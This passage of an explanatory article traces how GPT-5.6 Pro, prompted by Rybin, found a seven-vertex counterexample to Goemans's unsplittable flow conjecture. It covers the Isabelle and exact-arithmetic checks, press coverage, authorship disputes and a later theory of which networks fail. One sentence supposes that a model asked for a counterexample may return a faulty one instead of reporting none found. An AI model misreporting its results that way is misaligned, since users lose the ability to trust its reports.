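With an allowance of 16 instead of 15, the three pairs would again fit exactly, at a cost of 30. So this network refutes the conjecture for an allowance of D, but not for one of 16/15 D or more.

### The Isabelle proof

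The table has only eight rows, so few readers will doubt it. A formal proof still has some use because its writer must state what the conjecture says and show that the list of paths is complete. Arthur Freitas Ramos, David Barros Hulak and Ruy de Queiroz wrote one for Isabelle, which accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. Their entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, has the same date as Rybin's post, and the accompanying document is dated 7 August.

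The file, *Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, starts with general definitions. An instance consists of terminals with positive demands, a set of routes for each terminal, the arcs each route uses, and a nonnegative capacity and cost for every arc. A fractional flow must stay within the capacities.

Ramos and colleagues then define both versions of the conjecture, a weak one in which the excess on an arc is at most D and a strict one in which it is less than D.

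These definitions treat a route as a label with some arcs attached, so they don't show that the labels cover every path in the network. To address this, the file separately lists the seven vertices and gives the start and end of each of the nine arcs. It then defines a path from x to y as either empty, if x and y are the same vertex, or an arc that leaves x followed by a path from the end of that arc to y.

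From this definition, Isabelle classifies the paths by working back from the terminals:

1. No arc leaves a terminal, so the only path that starts there is the empty one.
2. Three paths start at w: the empty path and one to each of t2 and t3.
3. Five start at v, since a path can also go to t1 or on to w and beyond.
4. Seven start at u.
5. Ten start at s. One is empty, three end at u, v or w, and six end at a terminal.

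The six that end at a terminal are the free and paid paths, two for each terminal.

Isabelle next confirms that the fractional flow meets the demands, fills every arc to capacity and costs 58. For the lower bound, the file gives a formula for the load on each backbone arc. On s→u, for example, the load is 15 for t3, plus 15 if t1 takes its free path, plus 10 if t2 does. Isabelle checks all eight combinations of path choices and verifies that at least two terminals use paid paths whenever the backbone loads stay within the limits. Another lemma shows that the cost is 30 times the number of paid paths.

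If the weak version held for this flow, some unsplittable flow would cost at least 60 and at most 58, which is impossible. The weak version is therefore false, and so is the strict version. A further corollary gives the same bound of 60 when overload is measured against the capacities, as in the wording of Rybin's post.

Ramos and colleagues disclose that they used AI assistance for "proof engineering", the work of getting a proof into a form that Isabelle accepts. This does not weaken the result, since Isabelle checks the finished proof regardless of how they produced it. Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions match Goemans's conjecture, so a person has to read them, but they are short and follow the published statement closely.

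### An independent check in exact arithmetic

Koyar Afrasyab's *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026) generalises the example. The software published with the paper includes a checker for Rybin's original network, which provides another verification, dating from five days after the announcement. The checker uses the list of arcs to find the six paths from the source to the terminals, rather than relying on a supplied list of paths, and then goes through all eight routings.

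The program is written in Python and uses exact fractions. Computers usually store numbers such as 1/3 approximately, and a small error could matter when a load exceeds its limit by a narrow margin. In Rybin's network the loads and margins are all whole numbers, so ordinary arithmetic would probably have been enough. Afrasyab needed exact fractions for a larger network in the same package, where the gap in cost is only 1/102. That network has 31 vertices, 45 arcs and 59,049 unsplittable routings.

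Afrasyab also tested the checker on deliberately faulty versions of the larger network, made for instance by adding a bypass or creating a free hybrid path. The checker rejects these versions, which shows that it does not simply approve every input.

Afrasyab derives the refutation from the numbers and the independent check, "not from the authority or eventual status of the announcement". The checker also confirms that the network is planar. Ignoring the directions of the arcs and replacing each terminal and its two arcs with a single link leaves four points, s, u, v and w, with a link between every two. One can draw this figure without crossings by placing one point inside a triangle formed by the other three.

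The two computer checks use different methods on the same instance. Isabelle derives the paths and the bound of 60 through a chain of lemmas, while Afrasyab's program lists every possibility and computes its loads and cost. Ge and colleagues also give a hand proof that compares the loads of the three conflicting pairs with the limits.

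## How four prompts led GPT-5.6 Pro to the counterexample

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only 13 days before Rybin's announcement. The launch post of 9 July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), introduces three models, of which Sol is the most capable. Pro and Enterprise subscribers could also select GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT, which is evidently the option that Rybin and the press call GPT-5.6 Pro.

"Pro" seems to mean a way of running the model rather than a separate model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for software developers, describes a pro mode that works with any GPT-5.6 model. In this mode, the model does more work before it returns a single final answer, so the user waits longer and pays for more computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* recommends Sol Pro for difficult and longer-running tasks. It still listed Sol Pro in November 2026, after GPT-6 came out.

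OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, compared with 72.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Unlike those problems, which have known answers, Goemans's conjecture was still an open problem.

Developers can give the model tools such as web search, file search and a code interpreter for running programs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ge and colleagues later used GPT-5.6 Pro in ChatGPT with a built-in Python environment. Rybin's search required running programs, because the model tested thousands of networks.

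### The first prompt and 53 minutes of failed tests

Rybin began his first prompt with "Construct a counterexample" and specified the "general (non-planar) case" of the conjecture. He then wrote "You should do a breakthrough" and asked for a structured counterexample.

The prompt did not state the conjecture, so the model had to supply the statement. It could easily have chosen the wrong one, because the 1999 theorem, which has no counterexample, carries the same three names. The remark about planarity was unnecessary, because the network the model eventually found is planar. Rybin may have thought non-planar networks more promising because Traub and colleagues had already proved the planar case with a doubled allowance.

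GPT-5.6 Pro reasoned for about 53 minutes. Ge and colleagues, who studied the public conversation, report that the model mostly designed gadgets, which are small pieces of network that each force a conflict between a few chosen paths. It then tried to join the gadgets into a complete network.

To judge a candidate, the model used an exact test based on weighted averages. The test takes an acyclic network with given demands and a given fractional flow, and has three steps:

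1. List every path from the source to each terminal, and combine the paths into every possible unsplittable flow.
2. Keep the unsplittable flows that are admissible.
3. Find out whether some weighted average of these has the same load as the fractional flow on every arc. A linear program can do this, with the weights as its unknowns.

Some list of prices gives a counterexample exactly when no such average exists. The test therefore covers all possible prices at once, so the search only has to vary the network, the demands and the fractional flow.

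The model reported testing 7,248 small layered networks and 378 larger random acyclic networks. In a layered network, the vertices are arranged in rows and arcs go from one row to the next. None of the tested networks was a counterexample, and the model's first reply did not contain one.

These 7,626 failures were weak evidence for the conjecture. Each test covers a single fractional flow, and a network that fails with one flow can succeed with another. Even the final network fails if the fractional flow sends 5 units instead of 4 to t2 along its free path.

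### Paths that the designer did not intend

When the model joined the gadgets, it needed arcs that let a path leave one gadget and enter the next, but these arcs also let other shipments through. This created hybrid paths, and when the model included them in the test, its apparent counterexamples disappeared.

A small network with two gadgets shows how this happens. It has a source s, junctions p, q and r, and terminals t1 and t2, each with a demand of 10. The designer has four paths in mind:

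- t1 has a free path, s→p→q→r→t1, and a paid path, s→t1, which costs 1 per unit.
- t2 has two free paths, s→p→t2 and s→q→r→t2.

The arcs s→p and q→r are the gadgets. The free path to t1 crosses both of them, and each path to t2 crosses one.

The fractional flow sends 2 units to t1 along the free path and 8 along the paid path, at a cost of 8. It sends 5 units to t2 along each of t2's two paths. Each gadget arc then carries 7 units and has a limit of 17. If the whole shipment for t1 takes the free path, it puts 10 units on each gadget arc. Either path for t2 adds another 10 to one of them, bringing it to 20, which is over the limit. The shipment for t1 must therefore take the paid path, at a cost of 10.

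This two-terminal construction fails as a counterexample because the arc s→q, which the designer added for t2, also begins a third path to t1, s→q→r→t1. This hybrid path has zero cost and avoids the first gadget. If the shipment for t1 takes it and the shipment for t2 goes through p, every arc stays within its limit and the routing has zero cost, so the apparent cost gap of 2 disappears.

The designer might try to repair the example by charging for s→q, but the weighted-average test shows that no prices will work. Four admissible routings average to the fractional flow:

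| Weight | Path for t1 | Path for t2 | Cost at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | s→q→r→t1 (hybrid) | s→p→t2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | s→t1 | s→p→q→r→t2 (hybrid) | 10 |
| 0.3 | s→t1 | s→p→t2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | s→t1 | s→q→r→t2 | 10 |

For example, only the second routing uses p→q, so the average load there is 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as in the fractional flow. The loads on the other seven arcs match too.

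A designer cannot forbid the hybrid paths, because Goemans's conjecture lets a shipment follow any path in the network. For a given fractional flow, an extra path can only add admissible routings, which makes a counterexample less likely.

### Partial results in rounds two and three

Rybin's second prompt asked the model to continue its research and find "a complete unconditional counterexample". The third told it to keep searching and to "Have a clear strategy" based on a deeper understanding of the problem's structure. The model reasoned for about 89 minutes in the second round and 94 in the third. It found no counterexample in either round, but it began to rule out some forms a counterexample could take.

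GPT-5.6 Pro showed that the demands in a counterexample cannot all be equal. Mathematicians already knew this from the standard argument for rounding equal shipments without raising the cost. The result rules out the two-gadget example, whose demands are both 10.

The model also explained why one of its own constructions, which Ge and colleagues call a two-terminal anchor, had failed. An example with demands of 15 and 10 shows the limits of using two terminals. Suppose each has one free path and one paid path, no other terminal has a choice, and the two free paths conflict on some arc. The allowance is 15, so the two whole shipments, which total 25 units, must exceed their fractional load on that arc by more than 15. The fractional flow therefore sends a total of fewer than 10 units along the two free paths.

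Ten units would be all of the smaller shipment or two thirds of the larger one, so the free shares of the two shipments must add up to less than 1. A weighted average of routings that each send at most one shipment free can match any such shares, which rules out a counterexample.

With a third terminal, every pair of shares can add up to less than 1 while all three add up to more than 1. In Rybin's final network, the pairs add up to 11/15, 2/3 and 11/15, and all three add up to 16/15.

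The partial results suggested that a counterexample would need several terminals with unequal demands, and conflicts spread across the whole network rather than confined to one gadget. They did not prove this or point to a particular network. It is also unclear what the third prompt's request for a strategy achieved, because Ge and colleagues describe the second and third rounds together without saying which result came first.

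### The network and its three inequalities

Rybin's last prompt began "It's enough of partial results" and again asked for a complete, unconditional counterexample. After about 88 minutes, GPT-5.6 Pro returned the seven-vertex network. The four rounds took 324 minutes in total.

How the model arrived at this network is unknown. Ge and colleagues could not find the step in the public conversation. They think it plausible that repeated failures had narrowed the possibilities to a few networks, including this one, but none of the partial results leads directly to it. The model could also have found it in a further round of computer tests, or by varying a failed design. Pro mode returns only one final answer after its extra work, so the decisive attempt may never have appeared in the conversation.

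The choice of numbers is much easier to follow. The model treated the two outer terminals, t1 and t3, alike. It set their demands to 1 and the demand of t2 to β, which is at most 1. In the fractional flow, a share r of the shipments for t1 and t3 and a share q of the shipment for t2 take the free paths. This leaves three numbers to choose, and the model gave three conditions for a counterexample:

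| Condition | What it ensures | Rybin's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| β(1 − q) > r | t2 conflicts with t1 on s→u and with t3 on v→w | 6/15 > 5/15 |
| 1 > 2r + βq | t1 and t3 conflict on u→v | 15/15 > 14/15 |
| 2r + q > 1 | The free shares add up to more than one whole shipment | 16/15 > 15/15 |

The first condition comes from v→w, where the fractional load is βq + r, so the limit is βq + r + 1. Whole shipments for t2 and t3 put β + 1 on the arc, which exceeds the limit exactly when β(1 − q) > r. On s→u, the shipment for t3 adds 1 to both the fractional load and the unsplittable load, so t1 and t2 conflict under the same condition. On u→v, whole shipments for t1 and t3 put 2 on the arc, where the limit is 2r + βq + 1.

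Dividing Rybin's demands by 15 gives β = 2/3, with r = 1/3 and q = 2/5. All three conditions then hold with a margin of exactly 1/15. In the original units, the margin for the two conditions on loads is one unit of flow, the smallest possible when every load is a whole number.

The conditions also require β to be strictly between 1/2 and 1. The second and third together give q > 1 − 2r > βq, so β < 1. The third also gives 1 − q < 2r, so the first can hold only if β > 1/2. If the outer demands are 15, the demand of t2 must therefore be strictly between 7.5 and 15. If it is 10 and the outer terminals each receive 5 units for free, the only whole number of units t2 can receive for free is 4.

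The model presented its conditions as sufficient for a counterexample. Ge and colleagues later proved that the conditions are also necessary on this network when the two outer terminals are treated alike. They add that the conversation does not show how rigorously the model derived the conditions.

The model also did not explain its prices, which make each shipment cost 30 when it is sent whole along its paid path. For shipments of 15 and 10 units, 30 is the smallest equal cost that allows whole-number prices per unit.

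In the final network, each paid path ends with an arc straight into its terminal, which avoids the trouble that hybrid paths had caused earlier. If the arc s→t2 ended at w instead, at the same price of 3 per unit, and the paid path to t2 continued along w→t2, the shipment for t3 could take the hybrid path s→w→t3. This would cost 45, more than the 30 for its own paid path, but it would keep the shipment off s→u. The shipments for t1 and t2 could then both travel free without exceeding any limit. The total cost would be 45, less than the fractional flow's 58, so the network would no longer be a counterexample.

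### What Rybin contributed

The four prompts contain 58 words, counting the misprint "astructured" as two, and include no network, numbers or lemma. PCWPlus.hu's *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést* reports that Rybin essentially only asked for a counterexample and then urged the model to go on, without leading it through a derivation.

Rybin probably did not attach a file to the first prompt, though the wording of the prompts alone cannot rule it out. An attachment would change this account, especially if it held notes from his earlier attempts. The prompts do not refer to one, and Ge and colleagues, who print all four in full, do not mention any. In their own experiments, by contrast, they supplied a note on the theory and told the model to read it.

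The mathematics in the conversation therefore seems to have come from the model. Rybin chose the problem, decided that the model should try to disprove the conjecture, and kept rejecting partial results.

The problem suited this method because a counterexample could be small enough to check by hand, so a wrong answer would take little time to catch. Easy checking matters when a user tells a model to find something that may not exist, since the model may return a faulty example instead of reporting that it found none.

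Telling the model to disprove the conjecture also focused the search. Specialists had mostly tried to prove it, and a model asked to settle the question either way might have spent some of its five hours doing the same. But if the conjecture had been true, the instruction would have wasted all five hours. Rybin had once hoped to settle the question either way, and he gave no reason in the prompts for now asking only for a disproof.

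Rybin's persistence mattered, because GPT-5.6 Pro had not found a counterexample by its third reply, after nearly four hours of reasoning. But someone who had not followed the mathematics could have written his follow-up prompts, since none of them corrects an error, comments on a particular network or suggests a new idea.

A longer prompt can also give such instructions in advance. In July 2026 OpenAI used one to direct a team of AI agents towards a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, another old problem about graphs. OpenAI told the agents to "Reject status reports" and to launch new rounds when their current approaches failed. If no complete proof passed checking, the agents could report the strongest partial result and the exact gap that remained, an option that Rybin's final prompt did not include.

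There is no evidence that the call for a "breakthrough" helped. OpenAI advises users of pro mode to state the goal and the criteria for success, and says they don't need to tell the model to think harder. Going by that advice, the request for a complete, unconditional counterexample was probably what helped. Testing this would require running the conversation many times with different wording, and we can't tell from one successful conversation how often the same four prompts would work.

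Rybin's earlier attempts with o1 and o3 had failed, which suggests that much of the later success came from using a newer model. But the comparison is loose, because he may have given o1 and o3 different instructions or less time.

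## July and August 2026: reactions from the press and from researchers

Dinitz, Garg and Goemans do not appear to have commented publicly in July or August 2026, and neither do Skutella, Traub, Vargas Koch, Zenklusen or Swamy, who had proved many of the partial results. A specialist could check the eight routings in a few minutes, so their silence is not a sign of doubt. Nobody in the field publicly confirmed or corrected Rybin's impression that almost every expert on graph flows had considered the problem.

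The first written responses came from researchers who had not written any of the main papers on the conjecture. Afrasyab's check appeared five days after the announcement, and Ramos and colleagues published the document with the Isabelle proof in August. They call the network a counterexample "announced by" Rybin, a phrase that does not specify who found it.

### A tweet and a chat link

Most of the early discussion took place online. *Someone saw a public transcript of GPT-5.6 Pro*, a blog post by the training company Enterprise DNA, reports that the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, and received 1,066 points. The story also spread to r/singularity, a Reddit forum about AI.

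Simo Ryu, a machine-learning engineer, said that a tweet and a link to a chat could now settle a conjecture. This had happened twice within a few days. Alpöge had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in an equally short post, which the Monash Lens article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls "very casual".

A post was enough in both cases because a reader could check the whole claim from it, though few proofs are short enough to announce this way. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial function can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Alpöge's function, which turns three numbers into three others, meets this condition but sends both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) to (2, 6, 0), so it cannot be reversed.

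After an AI result in May, 16 mathematicians had already published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), they asked researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and publish in peer-reviewed outlets. They also warned against announcing claims before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels.

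Rybin's post met the first request unusually well because it linked to the conversation. It did not cite earlier work, and no journal had reviewed the result. The lack of review mattered less than it would have for a long proof, which can take experts months to check.

### Who is the author?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, asked who the author of the result was. Computer scientists had faced a similar question in May, when OpenAI published a result on the unit distance problem in a paper that names only "OpenAI" as its author. Paul Erdős had posed the problem 80 years earlier, asking how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

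*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes the dispute over credit that followed. One of the blog's writers had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

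Rybin also came in at the last stage of the process, so Bubeck's reasoning would give much of the credit to OpenAI. But OpenAI had run the unit distance project itself, while its contribution to Rybin's disproof was the model he used.

Most publishers' rules do not allow GPT-5.6 Pro to be an author. According to Computational Complexity, these publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. A journal article on the counterexample would therefore probably have listed Rybin alone and disclosed what the model did.

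Rybin meets the responsibility requirement for authorship, since he put his name to a claim that would have embarrassed him if it were false. His case is weaker if an author must also have contributed substantially to the mathematics, because his prompts contain no mathematics. Choosing a good problem and refusing partial answers are real contributions, but mathematicians have usually thanked people for those instead of making them authors.

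Priority is another difficulty. Scientific American reported that two groups had used the same model on the same question in quantum cryptography and obtained results almost simultaneously. The question concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from copying an encrypted message. The cryptographer Prabhanjan Ananth told the magazine that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it".

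No rival claim to the flow counterexample is known. But any subscriber with access to the model could have sent the same 58-word prompt in the 13 days between the model's release and Rybin's post, so Rybin has priority largely because he thought to send it.

### Headlines in Russia, Greece and Hungary

Russian headlines credited the mathematician with refuting the conjecture, while Greek and Hungarian headlines credited ChatGPT. Life.ru wrote on 23 July that a mathematician from Nizhny Tagil had refuted it "with ChatGPT". The Moscow newspaper Вечерняя Москва used the headline *Российский математик опроверг существовавшую 30 лет гипотезу благодаря ChatGPT* ("Russian mathematician refutes 30-year-old hypothesis thanks to ChatGPT").

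The Russian reports presented the disproof as a local success story. Вечерняя Москва took its report from the Telegram channel Mash and said scientists had struggled with the conjecture for almost three decades. Life.ru gave more detail about Rybin's education and described the mathematics quite well, including the costs of 58 and 60. It also warned readers not to expect a cure for traffic jams. It credited HSE University's register of diplomas with bringing the problem to light, although the conjecture had appeared in Skutella's 2001 paper.

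Life.ru added that algorithm developers would now have to allow for extra cost or load when turning an ideal plan into real routes. They already had to, because nobody had found a general method that met Goemans's limit without raising the cost.

In Greece, Nikitas introduced Rybin as a company co-founder and focused on the speed of the result. The article opens with an AI-generated summary, under a notice that such summaries may contain mistakes. One point in the summary calls the model's work brief, and the next says it took five and a half hours. Nikitas also wrote that the model worked autonomously for that time, but it stopped three times and resumed only when Rybin told it to continue.

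PCWPlus.hu, a Hungarian technology site, was the most careful of these outlets. It claims only that ChatGPT "may have refuted" the conjecture in its headline of 26 July, and it explains why a single correct counterexample would be enough. It makes one mistake, saying that every undivided solution within the prescribed capacities costs at least 60. No undivided solution fits within the capacities, because the two arcs into t1 can carry 10 and 5 units and its shipment is 15. The figure of 60 applies when each arc may exceed its capacity by 15.

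In the same article, Rybin said that AI will not soon make mathematicians unnecessary. He considers AI systems particularly well suited to long searches through many possibilities, but thinks people are still needed to recognise which problems matter, check the answers and relate them to the rest of mathematics.

### Errors in the reports

The most common error came from the name "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture", which most reports copied from Rybin's post. A reader who looks up those three names finds the 1999 theorem and may conclude that it was wrong. PCWPlus.hu avoided the confusion by describing the theorem as proved and the conjecture about costs as a separate, open question.

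The figure of 30 years also came from the post, where Rybin wrote that the problem "was open for ~30 years", words that Nikitas reprinted. The figure fits Kleinberg's routing problem but not the conjecture. The conjecture adds a cost condition to a theorem first presented in 1998, so it can hardly be much older than its first known record, in January 2000.

Nikitas went further and called it one of the oldest open problems in graph theory, though several are much older. The cycle double cover conjecture, which GPT-5.6 Sol had proved less than two weeks before Rybin's announcement, dates from the 1970s.

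Reports also described the result as unverified, which was reasonable at first. Life.ru noted on 23 July that it had not gone through peer review or formal verification. PCWPlus.hu wrote on 26 July that independent mathematicians needed to examine it, but that anyone could check the example by direct calculation. Afrasyab's program did that calculation on 27 July. The Isabelle proof was available by early August at the latest, and from then on it was wrong to say that nobody had formally verified the counterexample.

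A subtler mistake appeared in an online explainer, which illustrated the counterexample with three equal demands. Such an example can look convincing. Suppose each of three terminals has a demand of 10 and receives 4 units along a free route and 6 along a route that costs 1 per unit. The fractional flow costs 18. Each pair of free routes shares one arc, which carries 8 units and has a limit of 18. Sending two whole shipments through that arc would put 20 units on it, so only one shipment can travel free, and the cheapest routing seems to cost 20.

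Drawing the network creates an extra free route. Let A, B and C be the shared arcs, in the order in which flow reaches them. The first terminal's free route crosses A and B, the second's crosses A and C, and the third's crosses B and C. The third route therefore needs a way from the source to B that avoids A. The first terminal's shipment can use it too, and then crosses only B. The second crosses A and C, so both travel free without exceeding any limit. The third takes its paid route, and the total cost is 10.

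Adding or moving links cannot rescue the sketch, because Goemans's conjecture holds on every network whose demands are all equal.

### Five agents look for more

Within hours of the announcement, the software entrepreneur Jared Zoneraich tried to repeat the success on other graph problems. Enterprise DNA reports that he ran five Devin agents in parallel. Devin, made by the company Cognition, uses language models to plan tasks, write programs and run them with little supervision.

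Critics objected that any credit belonged to the underlying models, not Devin. Giving the same models the same problems without the agent would test this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. None of the runs appears to have led to a result that other researchers confirmed.

Goemans's conjecture was also unusually convenient to test, because a program can quickly check a small network. For many other graph problems, even a correct counterexample is hard to recognise. Refuting the cycle double cover conjecture, for instance, would have required showing that some graph has no suitable set of cycles, and the number of sets to rule out grows very quickly with the size of the graph.

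Public successes are also little help in estimating how often such attempts fail. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems. It said that nobody had made progress on the main result of each for at least a decade, and that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The same information is missing for Rybin's result, since nobody knows how many people gave GPT-5.6 Pro an open conjecture that July without success.

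### The result among others of 2026

Rybin's counterexample was one of several AI results on old problems that summer. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that any graph without a bridge (an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph) has a collection of cycles that covers every edge exactly twice. Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came later that month. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called the Jacobian conjecture probably the biggest in which AI had yet played a significant role, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The flow conjecture was less famous, and was well known mainly to specialists in network algorithms.

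OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify the unit distance proof before announcing it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Rybin published his conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro immediately and left the checking to others. In its published prompt for the cycle double cover proof, OpenAI let the model divide the work among up to 64 agents and told it to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Rybin's four prompts set no minimum time.

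In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests why AI might solve such problems: people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed. The small size of Rybin's network fits this explanation. But it is equally possible that specialists spent plenty of time on Goemans's conjecture, most of it trying to find a proof. Experts had done this with the unit distance problem because they largely agreed with Erdős.

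Other mathematicians questioned the value of a counterexample. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said of the Jacobian result that one wants to learn something from an answer, and that finding one counterexample is a much smaller achievement than proving the conjecture would have been. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested that problem to Alpöge, said one could check the answer but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story".

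Their criticism applies only partly to the flow network. The network is small enough to show exactly where each pair of shipments conflicts, so a reader can see why sending shipments whole costs more in this case. But in July nobody knew which other networks behave the same way, or whether GPT-5.6 Pro's three inequalities covered all the numbers that produce a counterexample.

Readers needed only a table with eight rows to follow Rybin's disproof. In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than the known ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that this proof came with a certificate for the proof checker Lean, but that people still understood almost none of the new proofs.

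## November 2026: which networks and numbers break the conjecture

In November 2026, Ge and colleagues, researchers in Hong Kong and Beijing, published a theory that explains why Rybin's network breaks the conjecture and for which numbers. They start from a network on which the conjecture always holds and add one arc at a time until it can fail.

### Adding shortcuts to a tree

Removing the three arcs with nonzero cost from Rybin's network leaves the path s→u→v→w and the arcs v→t1, w→t2 and w→t3. These six arcs form an arborescence, so each terminal can be reached from s by only one path, and every fractional flow is already unsplittable.

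Ge and colleagues then give each terminal at most one shortcut. A shortcut enters the terminal from an earlier vertex on its path and skips at least one backbone arc. The shortcut to t1 can start at s or u, and those to t2 and t3 can start at s, u or v. Each terminal can also have no shortcut, so there are 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 networks.

No arc leaves a terminal, so a shortcut gives its own terminal a second path and creates no hybrid paths. As in Rybin's example, the path along the tree is the free path and the path using the shortcut is the paid path, although the proofs below allow any prices. A terminal's free share is the fraction of its demand that the fractional flow sends along its free path.

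As before, only the backbone arcs can exceed the allowance.

### Why one or two shortcuts are not enough

Of the 48 networks, 30 have fewer than three shortcuts. With one shortcut, only one terminal has two possible paths. Either path raises the load on any arc by at most that terminal's demand, so both routings are admissible. The fractional flow is a weighted average of the two routings, so at least one of them costs no more than the fractional flow.

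When the network has two shortcuts, let i and j be the terminals that have a choice of path, with demands dᵢ ≥ dⱼ and free shares αᵢ and αⱼ. The three routings that send at most one of the two terminals' shipments along its free path are always admissible.

If the routing with both i and j on their free paths is also admissible, the planner can choose each path independently, with probabilities equal to the shares. For free shares of 1/2 for i and 1/3 for j, the routing with both on their free paths gets weight 1/6, the one with only i gets 1/3, the one with only j gets 1/6, and the one with neither gets 1/3. The weighted average of these four routings is the fractional flow.

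If i and j conflict, they do so on a backbone arc that both free paths cross and both paid paths avoid. On that arc,

dᵢ + dⱼ > αᵢdᵢ + αⱼdⱼ + D.

Since D is at least dᵢ, subtracting D from both sides leaves at most dⱼ on the left. On the right, αᵢdᵢ + αⱼdⱼ is at least (αᵢ + αⱼ)dⱼ, so αᵢ + αⱼ is less than 1. An average of routings that send at most one shipment free can then match the fractional flow, as in GPT-5.6 Pro's failed two-terminal construction, so two shortcuts never give a counterexample.

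### Twelve ways to place three shortcuts

The remaining 18 networks have a shortcut to every terminal. Since t2 and t3 are interchangeable in the tree, only 12 of these networks are distinct. Ge and colleagues rule out all but Rybin's.

A terminal's choice of path affects a backbone arc only if its free path crosses the arc and its shortcut skips it. Two terminals can conflict only on an arc that both their choices affect.

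In six of the placements, the shortcut to t2 or t3 starts at v. Suppose the shortcut to t3 does. The shipment for t3 then crosses s→u and u→v on either path, and the choice of path affects only v→w, which the shipment for t1 never uses. Terminals t1 and t3 therefore cannot conflict, so any conflict involves t2.

In this case a single random number z between 0 and 1 can choose all three paths:

- t2 takes its free path if z is below α₂.
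- t1 takes its free path if z is above 1 − α₁.
- t3 takes its free path if z is above 1 − α₃.

Each terminal goes free with probability equal to its free share. If t1 and t2 conflict, their free shares sum to less than 1, as in the two-shortcut case, so they don't both go free for any value of z. The same is true of t2 and t3. With free shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the rule gives weight 0.4 to t2 alone, 0.3 to t1 and t3 together, 0.2 to t1 alone and 0.1 to none. All these routings are admissible, so there is no counterexample.

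In the other six placements, the shortcuts to t2 and t3 start at s or u. All three choices then affect u→v, and those of t2 and t3 affect v→w. The placements differ only on s→u:

| Start of the shortcuts to t1, t2 and t3 | Terminals whose choices affect s→u | Counterexample possible |
|---|---|---|
| s, s, s | t1, t2, t3 | no |
| s, s, u (Rybin) | t1, t2 | yes |
| s, u, u | t1 | no |
| u, s, s | t2, t3 | no |
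| u, s, u | t2 | no |
| u, u, u | none | no |

If only one or two pairs conflict, the random rule still works. When there are two conflicts, the terminal common to both takes the role of t2. If no pair conflicts, only the routing with all three shipments free can be inadmissible. If it is, the flow on the paid paths totals more than D. No demand is larger than D, so the paid shares add up to more than 1 and the free shares to less than 2. An average of routings with at most two free shipments can match any such shares.

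That leaves the case where all three pairs conflict. Let a, b and c be the amounts that t1, t2 and t3 receive along their free paths. Outside Rybin's placement, t1 can conflict with t2 or t3 only on an arc that all three choices affect, so

a + b + c < d₁ + d₂ − D and a + b + c < d₁ + d₃ − D.

The right-hand side of the first inequality is at most min(d₁, d₂), and that of the second is at most min(d₁, d₃). The total free flow is therefore smaller than every demand, so the free shares add up to less than 1. Sending one shipment free at a time, with weights equal to the shares, gives the fractional flow.

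Rybin's placement avoids this limit because t1 and t2 conflict on s→u, which the shipment for t3 crosses on either path. The free flow to t3 is not involved in that conflict, so the total free flow can exceed the smallest demand. In Rybin's example, the total free flow is 14 and the smallest demand is 10.

The theorem covers only this tree, with at most one shortcut per terminal. Ge and colleagues chose the tree by working backwards from Rybin's network, so their result does not rule out counterexamples on other networks.

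### The conflict polytope

A string of three digits describes any unsplittable flow on Rybin's network, with a 1 for each terminal that uses its free path and a 0 for each that uses its paid path. The conflict polytope is the set of all weighted averages of the admissible strings. A fractional flow is also a point in this space, and its coordinates are the shares of each terminal's demand that travel on the free path. Each terminal has only two paths, so these shares determine the whole flow. The flow is a weighted average of admissible routings exactly when its point lies in the polytope.

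When all three pairs conflict, the admissible strings are 000, 100, 010 and 001. Their averages form a tetrahedron in one corner of a cube with sides of length 1. Three of its faces lie along the sides of the cube, and the fourth is a slanted triangle that cuts across the corner. The tetrahedron contains the points with no negative coordinate for which

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1.

Rybin's flow is the point (1/3, 2/5, 1/3). Its coordinates add up to 16/15, so it lies just beyond the slanted face.

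The conflicts also form a graph, with a point for each terminal and a line between any two that conflict. The admissible strings correspond to stable sets, sets of points with no line between them. *Colouring t-perfect graphs* (Chudnovsky, Cook and colleagues, 2024) lists the standard inequalities for averages of stable sets. The values at two joined points add up to at most 1 (the edge inequality), and the values around a cycle of 2k + 1 points add up to at most k (the odd-cycle inequality).

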